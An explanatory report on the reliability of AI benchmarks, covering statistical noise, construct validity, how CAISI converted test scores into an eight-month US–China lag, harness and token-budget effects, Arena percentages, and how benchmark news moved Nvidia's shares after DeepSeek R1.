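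FrontierMath's Tier 4 reached its ceiling in 14 months. The best model solved about 5% of it in July 2025, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems, so a better model could gain at most one more. Correcting faulty problems between those dates explains little of the rise. About 38% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, so a perfect solver would have scored roughly 62%, and the early 5% was about 8% of that maximum.

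In an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads the organization's benchmarking team, argued that even a benchmark that models solve completely on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite fact. He considers GPQA a success because models took about two years to saturate it. But a test on which several models score close to the maximum can't show how far ahead the leading model is.

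Reaching a test's ceiling doesn't mean reaching the limit of the subject. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems from a collection posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two problems (3%), and the four other models solved none. AI systems had already resolved several open problems elsewhere, so the low score reflects difficult problems and a fixed budget, and is weak evidence of what a model could do with more money or more attempts.

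### How many points make a difference

A score of 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If two models at about that level each answered a separate random sample of 198 questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of √2 × 2.1, or about 3.0 points. To conclude at the usual 95% confidence level that one model is better, the gap would have to be at least 1.96 times that, or about 6 points (12 questions). Lowering that threshold to 3 points would take about 770 questions per model. With only 41 problems, as in Tier 4, two models scoring about 90% would need a gap of 13 points.

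In practice, testers usually give both models the same questions, which allows a tighter comparison. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better, so the comparison depends on the questions that only one of them gets right. Suppose model A gets 180 of the 198 right and model B gets 172, a gap of 4 points. By the calculation for separate samples, that gap could easily be luck. But suppose only one model was right on just 12 of the questions, and that model was A on 10 of them. If the models were equally good, each of the 12 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen only about 4% of the time, so A is probably better.

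The same totals could also come with much weaker evidence that A is better. If the models disagreed on 40 questions and A was right on 24 of them, the gap would still be 4 points, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 27% of the time. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the percentages, so they need the results for each question. Akhtar and colleagues had only published totals to work from, and their formula treats the models' errors as independent. This is another reason their index may overstate how hard it is to separate the top models.

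Only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers in a review led by the University of Oxford used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### What the questions measure

That review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), was mainly about construct validity. It began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

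About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness", which have several possible meanings or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

Bean and colleagues give an example of a mismatch that arose without anyone making a mistake. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a math competition that doesn't allow calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it would handle larger numbers, which are harder for language models. The questions suit the students they were written for, but they are a biased sample of the arithmetic people might give a model.

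The percentages are approximate, because when two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and its coverage ends in 2024, so it is a better guide to academic practice than to the tests in this year's launch posts.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested construct validity by comparing models' scores rather than by reviewing papers. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models in a similar order, and a benchmark of something else, such as knowledge, should rank them less similarly. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped four that were saturated and four whose results depended too much on how models formatted their answers, leaving 48 for analysis.

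Different reasoning benchmarks ranked models similarly, but their rankings matched those of knowledge benchmarks about as well. The researchers confirmed this with item response theory, a method that estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether giving each model a separate ability for each benchmark predicted held-back answers better than giving it a single ability for both. For reasoning and knowledge, separate abilities barely improved the predictions. A company that uses such a benchmark to advertise its model's "reasoning" would have almost as much justification for calling the same result "knowledge".

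A test's format, such as multiple choice or marking by another AI model, sometimes mattered more than its subject. Sharing a format increased agreement between two benchmarks about twice as much as being meant to measure the same thing did (0.28 against 0.14).

BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, seems to be partly a reasoning test. For example, a model might be told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to know. A model might choose John because of bias or because of poor reasoning, and it loses the point either way. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias tests. A developer could therefore improve a model's reasoning and report the higher BBQ score as progress on bias.

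These results don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability in AI models, because the 53 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters and larger models tend to be better at everything. Height and vocabulary would also correlate strongly in a group of people aged 3 to 30. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, identifies this problem in earlier attempts to extract abilities from scores, where the "general ability" was largely a stand-in for model size.

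Kearns' solution is a statistical model that uses an AI model's size to help predict its abilities, and its abilities to predict its scores, while allowing for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, this fitted the data better than the standard method from psychology. It was also better at predicting scores on benchmarks not used to fit it than the standard method from computer science, which estimates performance from scale but ignores measurement error. The approach is promising, but it requires each AI model's size, which the leading companies often keep secret.

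### Tests and real work

People who pay for AI models mostly want them to do work, so the most direct check is to compare test results with results on real tasks. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, retrospectively entered OpenAI's Codex 5.2 in a 2016 statistics competition. Each team had to write one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets that the team could not see. The organisers had generated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects. The human contestants' code was never published, so Codex was less likely to have memorised a solution.

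The researchers gave Codex the same instructions 20 times and got 20 programs, three of which did not run. Eight did about as well as mid-ranked human entries, and none matched the best human entries. Five produced absurd results, including two whose typical error was more than 100 billion times the normal spread of the outcome.

Perrett and colleagues contrast this with GDPval, a benchmark on which OpenAI compares its models' work with that of professionals. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals on 74.9% of the tasks. The two results are compatible, since GDPval covers many occupations and the competition was one difficult job in a specialised field. But GDPval's headline figure counts only wins, ties and losses, so a slightly worse answer and a catastrophic one lower it equally, even though the difference matters a great deal to an employer.

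The comparison was probably slightly unfair to the model. Human teams presumably tested and improved their entries before submitting them, while the researchers ran each Codex program unchanged. Errors of 100 billion are also easy to spot, so anyone who looked at the output would have discarded those programs. The programs that ran normally and gave mediocre estimates might do more harm, because nothing about them looks wrong. Codex 5.2 is several generations old, so the study is more useful as a guide to testing models than as evidence of what they can currently do.

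FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, grades only the final answer, which the model submits as a short computer program. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had 30 experts grade complete written solutions to ten problems. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's Tier 4, got seven right, but only four of its ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system built on Astra, got nine right, but the reviewers gave negative average scores to the explanations in about a third of its answers. Mathematicians need to be able to follow a proof and know where its ideas came from, and FrontierMath doesn't test whether a model explains its proofs clearly or credits earlier work.

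### What agreement between benchmarks supports

The best defence of benchmarks is that their results largely match. Desai and colleagues found strong correlations among capability tests, as Epoch AI had. If each score were mostly noise, contamination or quirks of format, a model that did well on one test would not do well on so many others. Rankings also mostly stayed the same after FrontierMath was corrected, although nearly half the problems had been faulty. This is a fairly strong argument for a buyer who wants a shortlist of good models. Tom Adamczewski, a research engineer at Epoch, argues in the same podcast as Burnham that people will always want a quick way to compare a new model with the old ones, so benchmarks will stay in use despite their flaws.

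But a correlation depends on the pattern of scores, not their level. If a faulty answer key cut every model's score by 40%, the correlation with other tests would not change, even though the scores would understate how much of the subject the models had mastered. Correlations across a wide range of models are also little help in comparing the few at the top. Large and small models differ so much that almost any test will rank them correctly, but Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in a different order on mathematics than on software.

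Even when tests agree on which model is better, they can disagree on how far ahead it is. Epoch estimated in May that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones on general benchmarks. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also attempted First Proof's ten problems. All of its solutions contained major errors, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. One system's results on ten problems can't establish the true gap, and Kimi K3 might have done better with different software around it. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a lag averaged over general benchmarks also holds in research mathematics.

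## How test scores become "months behind"

In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, estimated that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI read DeepSeek's own test results as suggesting a lag of about two months. To estimate the lag, CAISI (2026) ran a set of tests, combined the results into one rating per model, plotted the ratings against release dates and compared the two countries' trend lines. Some of the choices in this process can change the estimate by months.

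CAISI compared V4 with three American models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its smaller and cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
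| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Math | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Math | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Math | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| | **Combined rating** | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5 on the three math competitions. It was more than 30 points behind on the hacking challenges of CTF-Archive-Diamond, the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, where a model must rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language.

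### From answers to a rating

CAISI adapted item response theory, the method that Desai and colleagues used to check whether reasoning and knowledge tests measure different things. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

chance of success = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time. A model whose ability is one unit higher than the difficulty solves it 73% of the time, and one whose ability is two units higher solves it 88% of the time.

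The models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties are both unknown at the start, so a computer estimates them together by searching for the values that best fit the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. A task that only strong models solve is probably hard, and a model that solves hard tasks is probably strong. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests they take overlap enough. CAISI's chart uses results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

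The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal e^(θ − δ), so when two models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities. CAISI sets the ability scale so that each additional 200 points triples the odds. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a later joint report with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the scale as 400 points for ten times the odds. This is nearly the same, since tripling twice gives nine.

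GPT-5.5 and V4 are 460 points apart, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5, so GPT-5.5 solves it 12.5/13.5 of the time, or about 93%. GPT-5.5 should solve 58% of tasks that V4 solves 10% of the time, and 99% of tasks that V4 solves 90% of the time. The same gap in ability therefore raises the success rate by 48 percentage points on a hard task and 9 on an easy one.

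A 400-point gain on this scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% success rate to 91%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* instead describes this gain as a tenfold jump in the probability of success, which is impossible for a model that already succeeds half the time.

Except on the math test, where GPT-5.5 had a perfect score, the gaps between the scores in the table are smaller than the ratings suggest. The widest is on the hacking test, where GPT-5.5's 71% against V4's 32% is an odds ratio of only 5.2. Averaging probably explains much of the discrepancy. For example, a test might have equal numbers of three kinds of task, which V4 solves 3%, 50% and 97% of the time. With the 12.5 times higher odds that the ratings imply, GPT-5.5 would solve them 28%, 93% and 99.8% of the time. It would average 73% against V4's 50%,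 an odds ratio of 2.8, because the easiest and hardest tasks leave little room for a difference.

The rating also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, but its rating is 199 points lower. A single number can't show that a system is better at competition math and worse at hacking, so the rating averages the two. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* raises a similar objection to Epoch AI's general index and tries four abilities instead of one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its index also uses item response theory, but estimates a difficulty for each benchmark as a whole and adds a slope for how sharply the benchmark separates models.

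CAISI chose the simplest version of the theory, with no slopes. A chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* explains that in this version, if all the models take the same tasks, a model's total number of right answers contains all the information in the data about its ability. This property is called the sufficiency of sum scores. It makes no difference which tasks the model got right, so the choice of tasks, and the weight each one gets, matters a great deal.

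Thirty-five models is also a small group compared with those in human testing, for which statisticians developed these methods. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues simulated 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) and found that some fitting methods in use can give unreliable rankings when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly distributed. This is not evidence that CAISI's ratings are wrong, since a gap of 460 points is large and the simplest version of item response theory has the fewest quantities to estimate. But V4's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini is within the combined margins of error, even if the method is sound.

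### From a rating to months

CAISI plotted each leading model's rating against its release date and fitted one trend line to the American models and another to the Chinese ones. To find the lag, it looked at how much earlier the American line had reached the same height. If the American line is a + bt, where t is the date, then it reached V4's rating of 800 at

t* = (800 − a) / b

and the lag is V4's release date minus t*. Matching V4 to a single model gives about the same answer. V4 came out in April 2026 and performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

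The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap and contrasts it with the forward-looking gap, the time the laggard will need to reach the leader's present level. The two can be quite different. According to tomwong001, in *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, CAISI's chart shows the best Chinese rating rising from about 150 in January 2025 to 800 in April 2026, or about 43 points a month. At that rate, Chinese models would need nearly 11 months to gain the 460 points that separate V4 from GPT-5.5. scaling01 fitted lines to Epoch's index and got a similar pair of numbers, a backward-looking gap of six months and a forward-looking gap of 11 months for Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

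An official who wants to know how long a lead will last needs the forward-looking gap, but most published lags are backward-looking. The forward-looking gap is also less certain, because it assumes that the trend will continue.

The backward-looking gap hardly depends on how good the newest leading model is. If GPT-5.5 had scored 1,500, V4 would still have matched GPT-5, and the gap would still have been eight months. Only the fitted line would have moved a little. This helps to explain why two of Epoch AI's estimates seem to conflict. Epoch AI puts open-weight models four months behind closed ones, with an average gap of eight points on its index. But it also estimates that the leading models gain 14 points a year over the long run, and at that pace eight points would take about seven months. Both estimates can be right if the leading models have recently sped up and gained those eight points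 in about four months.

If GPT-5 was at about 800 on CAISI's scale, the best American rating rose by about 57 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, V4's margin of error of 28 points equals about half a month of progress, so it can't explain most of the difference between two months and eight.

### Two months or eight

The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, on which V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. DeepSeek's own technical report, which Willison quotes, put V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the leading models. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* mentions the same estimate but adds that the real gap feels larger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* considers DeepSeek's range broadly consistent with other estimates of about seven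 months. The two sides' own conclusions were therefore much closer than "two against eight" suggests.

DeepSeek does not seem to have invented any scores. It reported 90.1% on GPQA Diamond, according to handyai's *Model Drop*, and CAISI got 90%. The disagreement is mainly about which tests to use.

In a forum thread titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a commenter called ollin offered two interpretations of the table within hours of CAISI's report. The first was that DeepSeek had tuned V4 to public benchmarks and that the model was less capable on tasks DeepSeek could not have tuned it for. The second, less charitable interpretation was that a US government body had found that US models did best on tests that only the US government could run.

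The software results fit the first interpretation well. SWE-bench Verified is public, and OpenAI had already abandoned it as contaminated, while CAISI keeps PortBench private. GPT-5.5 scored about the same on both, but V4 scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified and 44% on PortBench. However, GPT-5.4 mini dropped about as far, from 73% to 41%, and its scores are within seven points of V4's on all eight tests that both completed. OpenAI may have tuned its small model to public tests too, or models of this strength may generally do well on familiar, self-contained problems and badly on long, unfamiliar ones, whoever makes them.

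The widest gap was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from 285 challenges on a university's cybersecurity platform and does not count among its held-out tests, so secrecy doesn't explain that gap either. CAISI had found a similar pattern in November 2025, when it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi scored 89.3% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, against GPT-5's 89.8%, but 40% on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Tuning to public tests may explain some of V4's results, but the kind of task seems to matter at least as much.

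Saturation explains most of the near-ties in math. All four models scored at least 90% on each competition, so a stronger model had little room to score much higher. Near the ceiling, small differences in score can correspond to large differences in ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), which applied the same statistics to safety tests, found that models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% could be nearly five standard units apart. In odds, those scores are about 22 to 1 and 999 to 1. But such differences depend on a few wrong answers, so one or two faulty questions could create or hide them.

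Saturation can't explain every close score, though. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad and research-level problems, no model scored above 79%, but V4 was still only five points behind GPT-5.5 and two ahead of Opus 4.6. The most likely explanation is that V4 really was close to the leaders in exam-style science and math.

CAISI's weighting also puts extra weight on the fields in which V4 did worst. The five fields count equally, as do the benchmarks within each field. If only the nine tests in the table counted, the hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 would each have 20% of the weight, because each is the only test in its field, while each math competition would have less than 7%. V4 would then be 20 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on average, and nearly 18 of those points would come from the hacking test, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. With equal weight for all nine tests, the gap would shrink to about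 14 points. These figures are rough, because CAISI works with odds on individual tasks and used more benchmarks in its full calculation. V4's hacking score has an extra source of error, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used its statistical model to estimate the rest.

CAISI works for a government with a stake in the answer, but it says it committed to its set of tests beforehand. If so, it could not have chosen them based on V4's poor scores. One of its charts is more selective, showing DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside only those from CAISI's set on which V4 lagged. The rating uses the whole set, so this selection affects the presentation more than the result.

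Neither choice of tests is neutral, because the size of the gap depends on the subject. V4 was almost level with the leading models on science problems but far behind them on cybersecurity. The eight-month figure is an average across subjects, with weights that CAISI chose.

### How the set-up moves a score

CAISI's scores for V4 also depend on how it ran the model. On SWE-bench Verified, V4 scored 74% in CAISI's test and 80.6% in DeepSeek's. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions to the model, its software and its limit on text. American models seem to score lower in CAISI's tests too. CAISI measured GPT-5 at 63% in its Kimi evaluation, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists it at about 73%. This is some evidence that CAISI's set-up lowers scores generally and doesn't especially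 disadvantage Chinese models, though CAISI may have changed the set-up between its Kimi and V4 evaluations.

The harness, or scaffold, matters most when the model works as an agent, because it supplies the tools, passes on their output and controls what the model can still see after many steps. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Changing the prompt and the randomness setting had much less effect on GPQA Diamond, where one model's average ranged from 74% to 80%. That benchmark has only 198 questions, so the difference could have been chance.

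Scores for open-weight models also depend on which company hosts them, and some companies do it badly. When Epoch ran the same models through different hosts, some cut answers short, returned empty replies or refused requests during busy periods. One host ignored the setting for how much reasoning the model should do. These problems affected newer models more than established ones, and independent testers want to test new models quickly. An early score for a Chinese open-weight model may therefore be too low because of bad hosting.

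CAISI avoided much of this by running V4 on its own rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check for errors, but GPQA only requires short answers to single questions, so this check could have missed a fault that appears only over many steps with tools. CAISI ran all the models in the same general-purpose agent. As with ARC Prize's standard harness, this may have understated the abilities of models that work best with their own company's software.

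Test scores also depend on the budget of *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. On a hard task, a model may need to explore, test and start again, and if it runs out of tokens before it finishes, the attempt counts as a failure. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from UK AISI, gave models far more tokens than usual and let them submit more than one answer. When a model's record of its work grew too long, the model could replace the older part with a summary.

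| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Repeated submission helped on all five benchmarks, by between 6 and 17 points. It helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, particularly when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. Such feedback is useful for finding the limit of what a model can do, but few people asking a real question know someone who already has the answer.

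In hacking tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. CAISI allowed one million on its own hacking test and on PortBench, although the limits are not directly comparable because CAISI counts some kinds of token more heavily than others. The models might well have scored higher on both tests with a higher limit.

A tight limit could understate V4's lag or exaggerate it. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models reached higher scores with large budgets and solved harder tasks, so a small fixed budget increasingly understates what the newest models can do. CAISI's limit may therefore have lowered GPT-5.5's score more than V4's and made the gap look too small. But the researchers tested only models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If V4 needs more tokens than its rivals to reach the same answer, the limit would have lowered V4's score more.

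Comparing models at equal token budgets also leaves out the price of a token. UK AISI estimated that a hacking exercise of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4. The same money would buy about 70 times as many tokens with V4, and no published lag accounts for this difference.

### Four to seven months for open models

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) measures a different lag, between open-weight and closed models, and only on hacking. It found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months in its tests of models released between January and September 2025.

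The two ends of the range come from two kinds of test, so the range is not a margin of error. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In long simulated attacks on computer networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

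V4 matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, places V4 somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would mean a lag of five to eight months. In the main simulated attack, V4 did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. V4 was therefore probably more than seven months behind on long tasks, and the British results for V4 are compatible with CAISI's estimate of eight months.

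UK AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it did not adapt its set-up to get the best out of them. When it raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, V4 and GLM-5.2 still matched the same closed models, so the short-task result is less likely to depend on the token budget. UK AISI also warns against applying the estimate to other abilities, or assuming that open-weight models will soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A lag calculated from past results would not reflect those jumps until an open-weight model failed to match them in time.

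Other estimates cover different models and periods. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put open models four to eight months behind in general, using outside data. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that the lag could be as long as nine months. The choice of index can matter as much as the choice of models. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated a lag of about 1.5 months on Artificial Analysis' index and about five months on Epoch's.

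### What the 2.7% gap means

Stanford's AI Index, published the month before CAISI's evaluation, says that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". In March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7%. A reader of both reports could easily think one of them must be wrong.

The 2.7% comes from Arena's ratings, which depend on visitors' votes. Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

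That percentage has no real meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary and only differences between ratings affect the predicted votes. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would fall to 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would rise to 8.4%, with the same votes. CAISI's ratings are of the same general type, and the same calculation would give GPT-5.5 a lead of 57.5% over V4.

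On a standard rating scale of this kind, the 39-point lead implies that voters would prefer the American model in about 56% of contests, ignoring ties. That small advantage matters to a company choosing a chatbot, but it is weak evidence of skill at hacking or long programming tasks, which visitors to a chat website rarely try. The AI Index warns that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

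The index's data also allow a rough conversion into months. The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, 39 points are worth about five months. A gap that had "effectively closed" as a percentage was therefore still within the usual range as a lag. A percentage measures how far apart two models' scores are, while a lag measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. For a given difference in scores, the lag is shorter when the leaders are improving faster.

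Press reports often mix units. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7%, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2.7% is a share of an Arena rating, while the earlier figures are differences in scores on ordinary benchmarks, so they can't be compared. The gap on Arena did shrink a great deal after 2023, but these figures don't show by how much.

Percentages from other organisations make the sequence even more confusing. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3%, "the lowest on record". Anyone who put these figures after Stanford's 2.7% would conclude that the gap had more than tripled in two months and then narrowed again.

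### Unreleased models, chips and users

CAISI's chart covers only publicly released models. Companies often have better ones in private, and some wait longer than others to release them. According to the blogger scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 also guesses that American companies' longer safety testing could hide another month of their lead. That may be right, but outsiders know even less about Chinese companies' unreleased models, so they can't tell how far apart the best private models are.

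A lag in months also leaves out computing power. If two countries had equally good models, but one had enough chips to run a million copies and the other had enough for only ten thousand, the first could do far more research, programming or hacking at the same time, as scaling01 points out.

A better rating also doesn't mean that more people use a model. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model so far. But in its first month, it had only a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for open-weight models, as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month.

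## How benchmark scores reach investors

A company whose model is clearly better than the free alternatives can charge more for it, so investors care about the size of its lead. Epoch AI suggests that the lead of closed models over open-weight models may be larger than benchmark scores show. Developers of open-weight models may concentrate their smaller budgets on a few fields such as coding, or on the benchmarks themselves, and neglect many other tasks that customers would pay for.

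Benchmark scores rarely reach investors on their own. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates how developers, buyers, regulators and funders respond to test results. It assumes that funders allocate capital according to benchmark scores, market adoption, media sentiment and past incidents. This isn't a finding about real investors, but the list is useful because a big launch brings scores, headlines and new users within days, and a share price responds to all of them.

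### Nvidia's fall after DeepSeek R1

On Monday 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17%. The company lost about $589 billion of market value, the most any company had ever lost in a day on the US stock market. Investors were reacting to at least three pieces of news about the Chinese company DeepSeek that had come out at different times, though commentators usually attribute the fall to R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek had released a week earlier.

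| News | Public since | Possible meaning for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's earlier model, V3, cost $5.6 million to train | Late December 2024 | Developers might need fewer chips |
| R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 | 20 January 2025 | Cheap training might be enough to match a leading American model |
| DeepSeek's app topped Apple's US chart of free apps | The weekend before the fall | Cheap models might win customers |

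DeepSeek's paper on R1 made fairly modest benchmark claims. It reported 79.8% on the 2024 AIME math competition, against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, against 75.7%. R1 also did well in Arena's blind votes, so there is little reason to think a false score caused the fall.

The cost claim was easier to misread. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek estimated a cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this left out earlier research and experiments. The figure was also for V3, not for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. Comparing it with an American company's whole research budget was misleading because the figure covered one training run, while the budget covered years of work.

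R1's high score probably mattered to Nvidia's investors because it made the model's low cost seem relevant to the best models. A high score alone gives investors no obvious reason to sell a chipmaker. If R1 had matched o1 but needed just as many chips, the result would have been neutral for Nvidia or even good, because one more company would have been buying chips. A cheap model with poor scores would not have threatened Nvidia either.

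The timing also suggests that the scores were not the sole cause of the fall. On 24 January, after four trading days with the scores public, Nvidia closed at $142.62, 3.6% higher than on the last trading day before R1's release. But that week's news of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, may have hidden a small negative effect. Some investors may also have learned of the scores only when the app became famous, in which case the app's popularity would have been how the scores reached them rather than a separate cause.

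Economists study such days with an *event study*, which compares a share's return with the return one would expect given the rest of the market:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a and b come from the share's past returns. The S&P 500 index fell about 1.5% that day. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the index (b = 2) and a is close to zero, its expected return was −3% and its abnormal return about −14%. The true abnormal fall was probably larger, because Nvidia made up nearly 7% of the index and so caused most of the index's fall. The calculation shows that something specific to Nvidia or its industry happened over the weekend, but not how much of the 14-point fall was due to the score, the cost or the app.

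Nvidia's shares rose 8.9% the next day, were back near $140 by the third week of February and reached a record high in June. The recovery suggests that the earlier fall was an overreaction but doesn't prove it, because investors had also received new information. In early February, Alphabet and Amazon announced plans to invest about $75 billion and $100 billion respectively that year, much of it in data centres. The causes of the sell-off after the launch of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 are also hard to separate.

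News about capability can also move a share price without any benchmark. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after reporters noticed a wrong answer about a space telescope in an advertisement for its chatbot Bard. One answer is almost no evidence of how capable a chatbot is, and investors may have been reacting more to the impression that Google was rushing to catch up with Microsoft, which had presented its own AI search engine the day before.

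### Funding rounds and bets on rank

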